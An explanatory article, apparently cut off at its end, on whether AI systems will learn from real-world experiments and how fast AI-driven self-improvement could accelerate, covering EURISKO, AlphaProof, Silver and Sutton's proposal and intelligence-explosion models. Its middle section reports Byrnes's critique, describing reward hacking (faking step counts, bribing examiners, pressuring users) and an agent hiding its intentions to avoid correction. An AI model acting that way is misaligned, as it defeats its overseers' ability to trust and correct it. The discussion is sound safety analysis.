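# Will AI systems learn from the real world, and how fast could experiments speed up their self-improvement?

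## What it means for an AI system to learn from the world

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, learned most of their abilities from text that people wrote and practice tasks that developers built. Researchers disagree about whether later systems will instead learn mainly from the world, by observing it and running experiments they design themselves. They also disagree about whether AI systems that do their own research would improve themselves at an accelerating rate, or whether slow experiments and scarce chips would limit the pace. Both disputes concern feedback loops, in which a system acts, observes the result, and changes itself or its next action in response.

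### How a model learns today

A language model is a neural network, made up of many simple processing units and numbers, called weights, that set how strongly each unit affects others. Training adjusts the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment of general-purpose AI, divides this process into stages. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, largely from the internet. For text, the model usually practises predicting the next fragment of a passage, and each error leads to a small adjustment of the weights. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting knowledge is broad but second-hand, since the model learns about chemistry experiments, for example, from accounts of them rather than by running them.

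The next stage is reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which behaviour that earns reward becomes more likely. Sometimes the reward reflects human preferences. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answer, so developers build training environments, which are artificial tasks with automatic scoring. A typical environment might contain software with a known bug. The model edits the code, a program runs the tests, and a pass earns reward. The model is already learning from consequences, but only those that a developer thought to build in. Drawing on experience at Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that it is much easier to simulate the computer that runs the model's commands than the person who oversees the work.

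The developer then deploys the model for real use. After that, its weights mostly stay fixed. Developers collect user feedback and retrain the model from time to time, but an ordinary conversation doesn't change the weights.

A model can still learn a good deal within that conversation, because everything said so far remains part of its input. A user can explain the rules of an invented card game and then play it against the model. An agent (a model connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line) can run a program, read the error message and try something else. How long a change lasts depends on where it is stored. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, orders the methods by how long their effects last. Revised answers vanish when the episode ends. Some experimental methods adjust the model's weights during use, and those adjustments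 last for a session. Changes to the software around the model, such as saved notes and new tools, can accumulate indefinitely. An agent that writes "this project needs the older version of the library" in a file can use that fact next week. But the note doesn't improve the model's underlying skill at debugging, whereas a human programmer would probably have become slightly better at it. Continual learning, in which a model learns during use and keeps what it learns, would close that gap.

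### Three sources of feedback

Chen and colleagues point to an influential finding that language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning without external feedback, and that trying to do so can make their answers worse. Nearly all the newer systems in the survey therefore check their work against something outside the model, such as a running program or a database. To go beyond what people already know, a system has to check its work through experiments or real use.

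Computational experiments run entirely on computers, and their duration varies enormously with the size of the test. Training a tiny model to try out an idea can take minutes, while a full pretraining run takes months. One system in the survey, A-Evolve-Training, managed the later training of a model with 30 billion weights. It proposed changes to the data and the training recipe, launched the runs, read the scores and decided what to keep, all without human involvement. It completed four rounds over several weeks, or roughly one a week. Quick scores can also be unreliable. Partway through, A-Evolve-Training's internal measure was reaching record highs while its results on the external target did not improve, and the system had to revise its search to account for this.

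AI systems in live use can get feedback from people and events. Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of its users, who typically respond within an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues say the whole cycle takes about five hours, from collecting reactions to releasing a retrained and tested version. Coding is a favourable case because a programmer soon notices when an edit fails. But someone who asks a model whether to open a second shop may not know for a year or more whether the advice was good.

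Physical experiments act on matter, cells, machines or devices, and their pace depends partly on the process under study. A biologist who puts a new gene into bacteria usually waits overnight for colonies to grow on the plate. A robot can prepare a thousand plates instead of ten, but the colonies still take a night to grow. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) makes the same distinction between liquid handling and data collection, which automation speeds up, and the underlying biology, which often has timescales that nobody can shorten. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives the much slower example of a drug's effects over decades of use, which more intelligence alone cannot reveal.

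### Recursive self-improvement

If an AI system can learn from experiments, it can also run experiments on AI. Recursive self-improvement happens when AI improves an AI system in a way that also makes the next improvement easier or faster. If a model finds a way to cut its own running costs by a fifth, the gain is one-off unless it helps produce another, for instance by paying for experiments that find further savings.

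Published definitions of self-improvement differ in how much they require. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) requires only that AI help with its own research and development and that the improved systems then help more. Anthropic, which develops Claude, reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Self-improvement may already have begun under the first definition, wherever programmers use one model to build the next, but it had not happened by mid-2026 under Anthropic's. Neither definition requires a single program that rewrites its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an arrangement of people, AI agents, automatic tests and computers that improves as a whole, and cautions that AI doing a growing share of the work does not by itself show that each cycle strengthens the next.

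One way to tell the cases apart is to measure them. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) writes J for a score on a common test and L for a learner. If the changed learner L′ scores higher, so that J(L′) > J(L), the system acts better, and that is all the comparison shows. To find out whether the training procedure P has improved, researchers must give the old and the new procedure the same untrained starting point, L₀, and the same budget, and then compare the results:

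J(P′(L₀)) > J(P(L₀))

Researchers also test the improver, the part of the system that studies past failures and writes new procedures, by running it with and without the knowledge it gained from earlier repairs. If the procedures it writes with that knowledge train better learners, experience has made it better at improving. In a school, the three separate findings would be that a pupil gets higher marks, a teaching method produces better pupils, and a department gets better at devising teaching methods.

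Even a positive result on the last comparison could reflect a one-time gain. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) therefore requires gains that continue along a sequence of systems, where each system helps produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Faster progress alone does not show this, because an industry can speed up by hiring more people even as each advance takes more work.

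Before any system could attempt self-improvement, Good (1965) argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, because it would by definition far surpass any person at every intellectual activity, including machine design. Good called the expected result an "intelligence explosion". In 1976, the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat began planning EURISKO, a program that searched for new concepts and new heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its own search. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the later theory. In the 2000s, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky defined recursive self-improvement as a growing capacity to improve, rather than better performance on tasks, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of itself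 once it has proved that the change is beneficial.

EURISKO shows how far a system can improve at a task without getting much better at improving. Lenat set it to design fleets for Traveller TCS, a war game with about 200 pages of rules. The program altered a fleet, simulated a battle (which took 2 to 30 minutes), and turned the differences between winner and loser into new design rules. It started with twenty large ships, close to what most human entrants brought. After some 1,300 hours of computing, it had reached a fleet of 96 slow ships, most of them heavily armoured, with many small weapons. This fleet won the 1981 tournament, and a redesigned one won again in 1982 under changed rules. In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win and the program about 40%, because he had gone through the results each morning and weeded out bad rules.

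The program was less successful at improving its own machinery. Lenat had stored the code that controlled the search in a form the program could edit, and reported that such editing "has always resulted in bugs". The program once created a rule that all machine-made rules were terrible and should be deleted. By luck, that rule was among the first it deleted. A general rule in favour of nearly extreme designs, learned for 1981, did help the program find a good fleet faster in 1982. But the basic loop of proposing, testing and keeping ideas remained the one Lenat had written.

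Lenat also concluded that automated discovery needs a field where the program can carry out experiments or simulate them. In a 1981 report, *The Nature of Heuristics*, he noted that a program might well propose experiments in molecular biology, but that no technology of the time could perform them automatically. Simulation avoids this problem but limits what the program can discover. A program that experiments inside a simulator built on Newton's physics might rediscover Newton's laws but could never arrive at Einstein's. EURISKO's best finds were loopholes in the game's rules, and Lenat thought few of them would apply to real ships.

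Current systems have gone further than EURISKO, though it is hard to say how much further. Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey*, conclude that AI systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later ones. They find no study that establishes reliably accelerating self-improvement.

### How fast a loop can turn

Suppose a research cycle takes ten days. The researcher spends four days choosing the question, designing the test and interpreting the result, and the experiment runs for the other six. An AI system that thinks ten times as fast cuts the four days to 0.4, so the cycle takes 6.4 days. Even if thinking were instant, the cycle would still take six days, so faster thinking alone can speed it up by a factor of at most 10/6, or about 1.7.

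This is an instance of Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about parallel processors in 1967. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) gives the formula. If a share p of the work speeds up by a factor N, the whole speeds up by

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

and S cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), however large N becomes. In the example p is 0.4, so the ceiling is 1/0.6. The ceiling depends heavily on p: if all but 1% of the work speeds up, it rises to 100. Companies run into the law in ordinary work. Anthropic found that once its model was writing much of the code, human review of that code became the new bottleneck.

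The law assumes that the six days are fixed, and much of the disagreement about self-improvement is about whether they are. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists ways to shorten or avoid the wait. A good enough thinker may find a quicker test of the same hypothesis, run many rough tests side by side, build a faster instrument, or notice that old data already contain the answer. The page's example is the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule because better methods and equipment let it map most of the genome in the last two years. In the ten-day cycle, cutting the experiment from six days to three would raise the ceiling from 1.7 to 3.3. Choosing experiments well enough to need only half as many would have the same effect on overall progress,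 even if each one still took six days. A learner with higher sample efficiency, meaning it needs less data to reach a given level of skill, could also manage with fewer experiments.

Some of the wait is hard to shorten with these methods. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a training run includes calculations that must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but shortening a single run takes a technical advance such as faster chips. More efficient algorithms can also shorten a run, as Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues from past experience with training runs. That possibility underlies the idea of a software intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates through better algorithms and data alone.

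How much research can speed up depends heavily on the part of the wait that nobody can remove. If thinking is instant and each cycle's discoveries make the next experiment 10% shorter, the cycles take 6 days, 5.4, 4.9 and so on. The total never passes 60 days, however many cycles there are, so in theory unlimited progress fits into two months. But if cells need two of the six days to grow, and only the other four days can shrink, the cycle levels off at two days. Research then runs three times as fast as in the first cycle and stops accelerating.

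Forecasters thus face two questions. The first is whether the loop closes, meaning that AI systems carry research from idea to improved successor without people doing the work, and each successor is better at producing the next. The second is how fast a closed loop runs, which depends on how long each experiment takes, how many can run at once and how much a system learns from each. The answers may differ by field. A loop could close in software, where some results come back within hours, while medical trials still took years.

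## The case that AI will learn mainly from its own experience

Some researchers expect that AI systems will learn mainly from the results of their own actions. David Silver and Richard Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), predict that this data will eventually far exceed the human-made data used to train today's models. Sutton helped found the field of reinforcement learning. Silver, his former student, worked on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind systems that mastered the board game Go.

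Silver and Sutton argue that a system can become competent at many tasks by imitating people, but that in mathematics, programming and science, developers have already used most of the data good enough to improve a strong model, or soon will. Nor can any data set include a new theorem or drug before somebody discovers it. Artificial data from a fixed procedure helps only for a while, because the learner outgrows it. But the data from an agent's own experience can improve as the agent does. A chess program that plays against itself, for example, meets a stronger opponent each time it improves.

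Silver and Sutton say that progress from imitation alone is "demonstrably slowing", but they cite no measurement. Fast progress since then doesn't refute them, because current models also learn by reinforcement. Their point about undiscovered knowledge holds whether or not progress is slowing. But it doesn't show that AI needs a laboratory, because they also count work inside a computer as experience, and their best recent example took place entirely on a computer.

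### AlphaProof

AlphaProof is a Google DeepMind system that proves theorems in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. Silver and Sutton report that it began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more.

In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain how AlphaProof learns. Lean displays what a proof has established so far and what remains to be shown. AlphaProof proposes a tactic, a short command that advances the argument, and Lean either rejects it or updates the display. Each tactic subtracts one point, so a 12-step proof scores −12, which is better than the −20 for a 20-step proof. If a proof splits into parts, only the longest part counts. A neural network suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain, while a search program follows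 the most promising lines. The network then trains on the attempts that succeeded.

People contributed much more to AlphaProof than the 100,000 proofs. Its network first trained on about 300 billion tokens (fragments of text) of code and mathematics, and then on some 300,000 single steps from human proofs. For practice problems, a language model turned about a million problems written by people into 80 million formal statements. Mistranslations did little harm, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statement. AlphaProof is good evidence that a system can use experience to get well beyond its human examples, but much weaker evidence that it could learn without them.

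AlphaProof's main phase of practice took about 80,000 chip-days, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days, and its performance on unseen problems rose throughout. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. A separate geometry system solved a fourth, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Experts first translated the problems into Lean by hand, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). AlphaProof then practised for two to three days on variations of each problem it solved, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

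Lean checks proofs exactly, quickly and with little computation. AlphaZero had the same advantage, since the rules of chess determine who has won. Few tasks outside games, mathematics and programming offer similar feedback. The results of a business plan, for example, come late and depend on luck as well as the quality of the plan. It would also be hard to run enough trials in the physical world. A laboratory that ran 1,000 experiments a day would need about 270 years to run 100 million, so an agent learning from physical experiments would have to learn far more from each trial than AlphaProof did.

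Silver and Sutton acknowledge much of this. They write that the older game-playing agents never moved from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones. They now expect to combine those agents' ability to discover new things with the breadth of language models. They also accept that physical trials take time, and suggest that this could act as a "natural brake" on self-improvement.

Even in mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can confirm that a theorem is true, but not that it is interesting or that a new concept is worth naming. Hubert and colleagues describe building new theory as a further challenge, because competition problems use a fixed set of concepts.

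### Long streams, real actions and learned predictions

Silver and Sutton expect experiential agents to differ from today's language models in four ways:

- They would learn over months or years in one continuous stream, instead of in short, separate conversations.
- They would act on the world and observe it through software, sensors and machines, as well as through text.
- Their rewards would come from the measured effects of what they do.
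- They would plan with predictions learned from experience, and might reason in ways that don't resemble human thought.

One of the paper's examples is a science agent with a goal such as discovering a new material. It would study real-world observations over a long period, run simulations and propose real experiments, and it might carry out experiments itself by controlling a robotic arm in a laboratory. Working over a long period matters because some useful steps have no immediate benefit. An experiment that rules out a whole family of alloys produces no new material that day, but it may save a year of work. An agent that aims only to give a good answer in the current conversation has no reason to run it.

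The agent would plan using a world model, a learned component that predicts the effects of an action. A health assistant might predict how recommending a local gym would affect a user's sleep, and then do the same for a podcast. It would recommend one of them, compare its prediction with what happened, and correct the model.

Silver and Sutton think that an AI system that imitates human reasoning would inherit human errors. A system that learned from the thinkers of 5,000 years ago might have attributed physical events to spirits, and one that learned from those of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by testing it against the world. This history is a strong argument that somebody has to run experiments, but a weaker one that the AI system has to run them itself, since people could give it the results, as they do now.

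### Rewards taken from the world

In much of today's training, a person judges an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton argue that this limits performance, because a model can't learn a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. They propose "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences. A language tutor could be rewarded based on exam results, and a climate agent based on carbon dioxide levels. People can also supply grounded rewards, for example by reporting whether a cake was good after eating it, rather than predicting from the recipe. Some of the paper's signals are less grounded. It suggests using measurements from a materials simulator to reward the search for a stronger material, so any error in the simulator would become an error in the reward.

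A single signal would make a poor general assistant, so Silver and Sutton sketch a reward that adapts to each user's goal. A neural network would read the agent's interactions with the user and the world, and output one number. For the request "improve my fitness", a simple version might be

reward = a × (heart-rate score) + b × (hours of sleep) + c × (steps taken)

The agent learns to raise this number. Meanwhile, the user reports how satisfied they are, and a second, slower process adjusts a, b and c in response. If the user complains of exhaustion, c might fall. In this way, a little human feedback could steer a lot of independent learning. The paper presents the scheme as a sketch and reports no test of it.

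In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably learn by reinforcement in roughly this way, but argues that the reward scheme would make it dangerous. His concern is reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. An agent rewarded for the user's steps could strap the tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward would give the agent a reason to pressure the user into reporting satisfaction. Byrnes thinks the slower process wouldn't help, because it only chooses among reward formulas that a capable agent could exploit.

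Silver and Sutton's main answer is gradual correction, which they compare to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when somebody exploits a loophole. In their example, if an agent began turning everything into paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it got far. They concede that this isn't guaranteed to work, and that people have fewer chances to step in when agents work alone for long periods.

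Byrnes accepts that developers can correct today's agents by switching them off and changing the reward when they misbehave. But he thinks an agent good enough at planning would foresee the correction as an obstacle to its goal, and might hide its intentions until nobody could stop it. The paper doesn't answer this, because it assumes the agent already wants to respond to human distress, and Byrnes asks where that wish would come from. He argues that today's language models pick up much of their ordinary decency by imitating people, and that an agent that learned from heart rates and exam marks would not pick it up this way. On this reasoning, an agent built on a language model should worry us less than one that learns from scratch.

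Existing systems support Byrnes's more modest claim, that optimizing hard for a measured signal leads a system away from the real goal. In a boat-racing game, one agent circled to score points instead of finishing the course. His forecast of deception and takeover is supported only by argument, because nobody has built an agent of the kind Silver and Sutton describe.

Reward hacking could also slow learning, because an agent that shakes the tracker learns nothing about fitness. One reader asked Byrnes whether developers would therefore have to solve reward hacking to build very capable systems. Byrnes replied that ordinary debugging should be enough to remove flagrant cheating. If so, reward hacking may not hold progress back for long, and the fixes may leave the deeper danger in place.

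### The big world argument

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed think no simulator will be good enough to replace real-world learning altogether. They explain why in an interview with the investment firm Sequoia, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026). Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. One reason is that the world contains other agents. Two of the largest AI systems could never model each other completely, since each is as complex as the other. Every agent must therefore rely on rough approximations. The best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in, so the agent has to keep learning as its surroundings change.

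Javed's example is a drone that finds its way by echolocation, like a bat. To create training data for it, engineers would first have to work out what good data looked like, so their expertise would limit what the drone could learn. A drone that learned from its own flights could learn without that expertise. The interviewers objected that some self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers at such companies keep comparing the simulator with real roads and correcting it, so the engineers are the ones learning from the real world. Javed wants agents to build their own simulators and correct them from experience.

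Sutton regards games and formal mathematics as special cases because their rules are known in advance. He said no system has yet learned a model of its world and then planned with it, but MuZero, a 2019 system that Silver helped build, did so for Atari games, Go, chess and shogi. Javed immediately narrowed Sutton's claim to planning with abstractions that the system discovers for itself.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the big world hypothesis with a rival, the "Platonic representation hypothesis". This is the idea that as models grow and take on more tasks, fewer internal descriptions can serve all of those tasks. The models would then converge on a description of the reality behind the tasks, and an agent with enough simulated practice could work in the real world immediately. Experiments have not settled either hypothesis.

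Researchers who accept the big world picture still need simulators, at least to compare learning methods. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes two requirements: extra capacity should never bring diminishing returns, and the best agent of any fixed size should never stop learning. Predicting what customers will want next year probably meets the second requirement, but arithmetic doesn't, because a system can learn it once and stop.

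The big world argument is a convincing reason to think no agent can be perfect everywhere, but we can't use it to estimate how much a model with fixed weights loses on a particular job. For many jobs, written notes and frequent retraining may be good enough. Javed himself counts Cursor's retraining of its coding model on user reactions as continual learning, though he considers it inefficient because it pools thousands of users instead of learning from one.

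### What their companies are building

Fortune (2026) reported that Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence. In April the London company raised $1.1 billion, which Fortune called Europe's largest seed investment. In a press release, *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission* (2026), the company says it wants to build a "superlearner", a system that would work out everything it knows for itself, from basic movement to intellectual breakthroughs. The mission statement gives no target date.

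Huang and Lin, two of its investors, add in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the system will have no pretraining and will not imitate people. This plan is bolder than the one behind AlphaProof, which depended on both. They also write that the agent will learn "in a world built to teach it". If they mean a simulated world, Silver is relying on a method that Sutton distrusts.

Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in Toronto in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. Its agents are meant to learn in real time and form their own concepts. Sutton outlined the design in a 2025 talk, *The Oak Architecture*. The agent picks out a feature of its experience, sets itself the goal of bringing it about, learns how to do so, and learns to predict what follows. A household robot might notice that doors can be open, practise opening them,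 and then treat "open the door" as a single step in its plans.

In the Sequoia interview, Sutton hopes to have much better continual learning "in the next couple years". The long-term target is a model with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Javed says this is impossible with current technology but could be feasible in five to ten years. Sutton assumes that computing efficiency doubles every 18 months, which gives a hundredfold gain over ten years but only about a tenfold gain over five. To reach 20 watts in ten years, the design would therefore have to run on 2,000 watts today, and to reach it in five, on about 200 watts. Javed believes the right algorithm could already beat 2,000 watts, but offers no working system as evidence. He also expects the new approach to perform worse than existing models at first, so weak early results would not count for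 much against it.

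## The case that self-improvement can start inside a data centre

Silver and Sutton expect the next large gains to come from a different way of learning, but other researchers think self-improvement could begin with the methods AI companies already use, because nearly all experiments in AI research run on computers. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make this argument in a 2025 report from Forethought, a research group. They describe an automated AI researcher, a system that can carry out whole research projects on its own. Such a system could find better software, run on that software, and so find the next improvement sooner. This loop would need no new chips, laboratories or customers. Factories and robots would matter later, when far more capable systems could work on them.

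Eth and Davidson define software as everything in an AI system except the hardware, so it includes the training method, the data and the tools around the finished model. They estimate that software efficiency, the useful work a system gets from a given amount of computing, was doubling about every six months when they wrote.

The argument starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so a company that has just trained an automated researcher could use the same chips to run a great many copies. For a leading model of early 2025, the number was probably in the hundreds of thousands, and it rises as models grow. With 100 times the computing for training, developers would typically make the model ten times bigger and train it on ten times as much data. Each copy would then need ten times as much computing to run, so the chips used for training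 could run ten times as many copies. These copies might be slow at first. If each had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

### When each improvement speeds up the next

A bigger workforce speeds up research once, but progress keeps accelerating only if research capacity grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with imaginary AI researchers that each write one paper a month. At first the chips can run only one researcher, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two. If the next doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing.

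Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and the number needed rises by half with each doubling after that. The pair finish the second doubling in a month and a half, and every later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. In theory, efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. Progress accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last, and slows if it takes more.

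Outside the example, Eth and Davidson express the same comparison with a number, r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. If S is software efficiency and K is cumulative research, then S grows in proportion to K^r. To double S, K must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. But the workforce has also doubled, because the same chips now run twice as many researchers. Dividing by two gives

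time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

With r = 1.2, the factor is about 0.89. If the first doubling takes a month, the next three take 0.89, 0.79 and 0.71 months. Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take a little over six months, and the formula predicts infinite improvement shortly after nine months. In practice some physical limit would stop the growth, because r must fall to zero as software approaches the best the hardware allows.

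With r = 0.8, the factor is about 1.19, and the first four doublings take 1, 1.19, 1.41 and 1.68 months. The first year still brings almost seven doublings, or more than a hundredfold improvement, but the second brings only three. Self-improvement that is slowing down can therefore still be very fast for a while. Eth and Davidson think that even a "fizzle" might produce roughly a year's worth of progress at today's overall pace without any new chips, when AI could already do its own research.

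### Estimating r from human research

Researchers can estimate r before anyone builds an automated researcher, by comparing the growth of human research effort with the improvement in software. The best data come from image recognition, where the research organisation Epoch AI measured effort by the number of people publishing and reached a central estimate of 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for allocating resources optimally), 1.6 for sample efficiency in reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Only some of these fields resemble the work of building language models.

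Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start from the image recognition figure and adjust it for what would be different once AI did the research:

| Adjustment | Resulting r |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Cheaper training also allows more capable models (doubles r) | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after pretraining | 4 |
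| The computing power for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get bigger machines, which made new methods possible | 1.7 |
| Researchers will have used up more of the easy gains by about 2030 | 1.2 |

The result depends heavily on the first adjustment, in which Davidson and Houlden double r because small machine learning experiments suggest a factor of about 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Every later step multiplies r by some factor, so leaving out this doubling would halve the final figure to 0.6, and progress would slow down from the start. Leaving out the adjustment for bigger machines would raise the figure to about 2.1. Davidson and Houlden allow for such errors by using a range from 0.4 to 3.6. About 60% of that range lies above 1 on the logarithmic scale they use, so they think progress would probably accelerate. Eth and Davidson had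 earlier put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that hardware stayed fixed and people did not intervene.

Better statistics alone may not settle the matter. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models that fall on both sides of 1, and stresses that the available data measure research effort and results poorly. Counting authors, for instance, gives equal weight to the effort behind a student's first paper and a veteran's best work. Results are no easier to measure. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that it is unclear how to combine doing an old task more cheaply and doing a new one for the first time into a single measure of progress.

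Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* identifies two further errors in some earlier analyses. They underestimated how fast software had improved, and correcting this makes an explosion look more likely. They also ignored innovations that help only in very large training runs. A company with a fixed stock of chips might be unable to find or use these innovations, so correcting this error makes an explosion look less likely. Epoch AI considers the net effect unclear. How far chips limit experiments is a separate, large dispute, and the historical values of r cannot resolve it because the numbers of chips and researchers grew together in the years they cover.

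### How much progress in a year

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how far it gets. To estimate that, Davidson and Houlden simulated what happens after a company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They kept the number of chips fixed and assumed that nobody pauses to check for safety or legal problems. They then measured the results in years of AI progress at recent rates:

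| Progress achieved | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden round the one-year figures to about 60% and 20%, and warn against taking more than one digit seriously. For scale, the first version of ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2, which could barely stay coherent.

The simulation uses a gentler formula than the one above, because adding researchers brings diminishing returns. Two people often have the same idea, and some steps have to wait for others. Davidson and Houlden write p for the strength of this effect, and the factor becomes

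2^(p(1/r − 1))

Their central value for p is 0.3, so doubling the research workforce overnight would raise the pace of progress by only about 23%. With r = 1.2, each doubling of software then takes 97% as long as the last, instead of 89%, and the pace of progress doubles after about 20 software doublings, instead of six. With r = 0.8, each doubling takes 105% as long as the last.

Because these effects are gradual, the results depend heavily on how much research speeds up when AI takes over the research. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to extra computing power. If software progress became six times faster and stayed there for a year, it would deliver three years' worth of overall progress. A twentyfold speed-up would deliver ten. They assume an initial speed-up of between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8. About 60% of their distribution lies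 above 6 and about 17% above 20, close to the final results of 57% and 18%. These results therefore mostly reflect the assumed initial speed-up, because later acceleration in some simulations and slowing in others roughly cancel out.

The evidence for that jump is thin. In one survey, five AI researchers estimated how much such a workforce would speed up AI progress. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20, with an average of about a tenfold speed-up in software. When asked about each source of the gain separately, they gave answers that implied a 28-fold speed-up. Davidson and Houlden also calculated the jump from their own formula. Making every researcher 30 times faster multiplies progress by 5.5, and having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by 2.8, for a total of about 15. The gain is much smaller than the 900-fold increase in research labour because the formula gives computing power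 half the weight and discounts work done in parallel. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median, 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

How long rapid progress could last depends on how far software is from its limits. Davidson and Houlden assume that training an automated researcher takes about 10^28 operations, while a person's brain performs roughly 10^24 in 30 years of learning. Matching human efficiency would therefore cut the computation needed by a factor of 10,000. They guess that better data and learning methods could make AI 10,000 to 10 billion times more efficient than that. Allowing for error, they assume there is room for 6 to 16 years' worth of progress in total. The largest recorded gain they found was a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2. The assumed distance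 to the limits matters less for the model's three-year result than for its ten-year one, which requires both distant limits and good returns until software gets close to them.

### The story told in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, describes such an explosion at a fictional company, OpenBrain. The company uses AI agents to automate most of its research, which then moves ten times as fast. The agents create Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher, and superintelligence follows within the year. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) explains that software comes first because a company can use a better algorithm almost immediately, in its next training run, while a better chip design takes a long time to manufacture in quantity.

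Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long people would take to make each advance without AI help, and then how much AI would speed up the work, instead of relying on r. Going from an AI system that matches the best human researcher to one that is vastly better might take people 19 years. AI would make that research 25 times as fast at the start and 250 times as fast at the end, which cuts the 19 years to about four months. The last step, to a system far better than people at every mental task, might take people 95 years, and AI would cut that to about five months.

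These estimates are mostly judgement, as Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge. For the 95-year step, their 80% range runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Davidson and Houlden calculate, very roughly, that their own model gives a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the central forecast behind *AI 2027*.

A later model from the group behind the scenario (AI Futures, 2025) makes research taste the main driver of progress. Research taste is judgement about which questions, experiments and results are worth pursuing. When chips are scarce, a system that writes code faster soon has too few to test it on, but one with better taste learns more from each test. In the fastest simulations, AI systems improve their taste more quickly than good ideas become harder to find, and better taste alone is enough to accelerate progress. In others, the feedback loop dies out, and superintelligence isn't reached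 until more chips are available.

Lifland estimates a 30% chance of getting from fully automated coding to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 60% chance in less than three. The model gave 26% and 43%. Lifland set the three-year figure well above the model's partly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, factories and the wider economy. On this view, self-improvement starts in software, but over three years these outside effects could do a good deal to sustain it.

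### The time it takes to train a successor

One objection is that better software doesn't produce a better AI system until somebody trains the successor. Training a leading model took about three months in early 2025. If every generation took that long, a company could produce at most four a year, however quickly its AI researchers had ideas.

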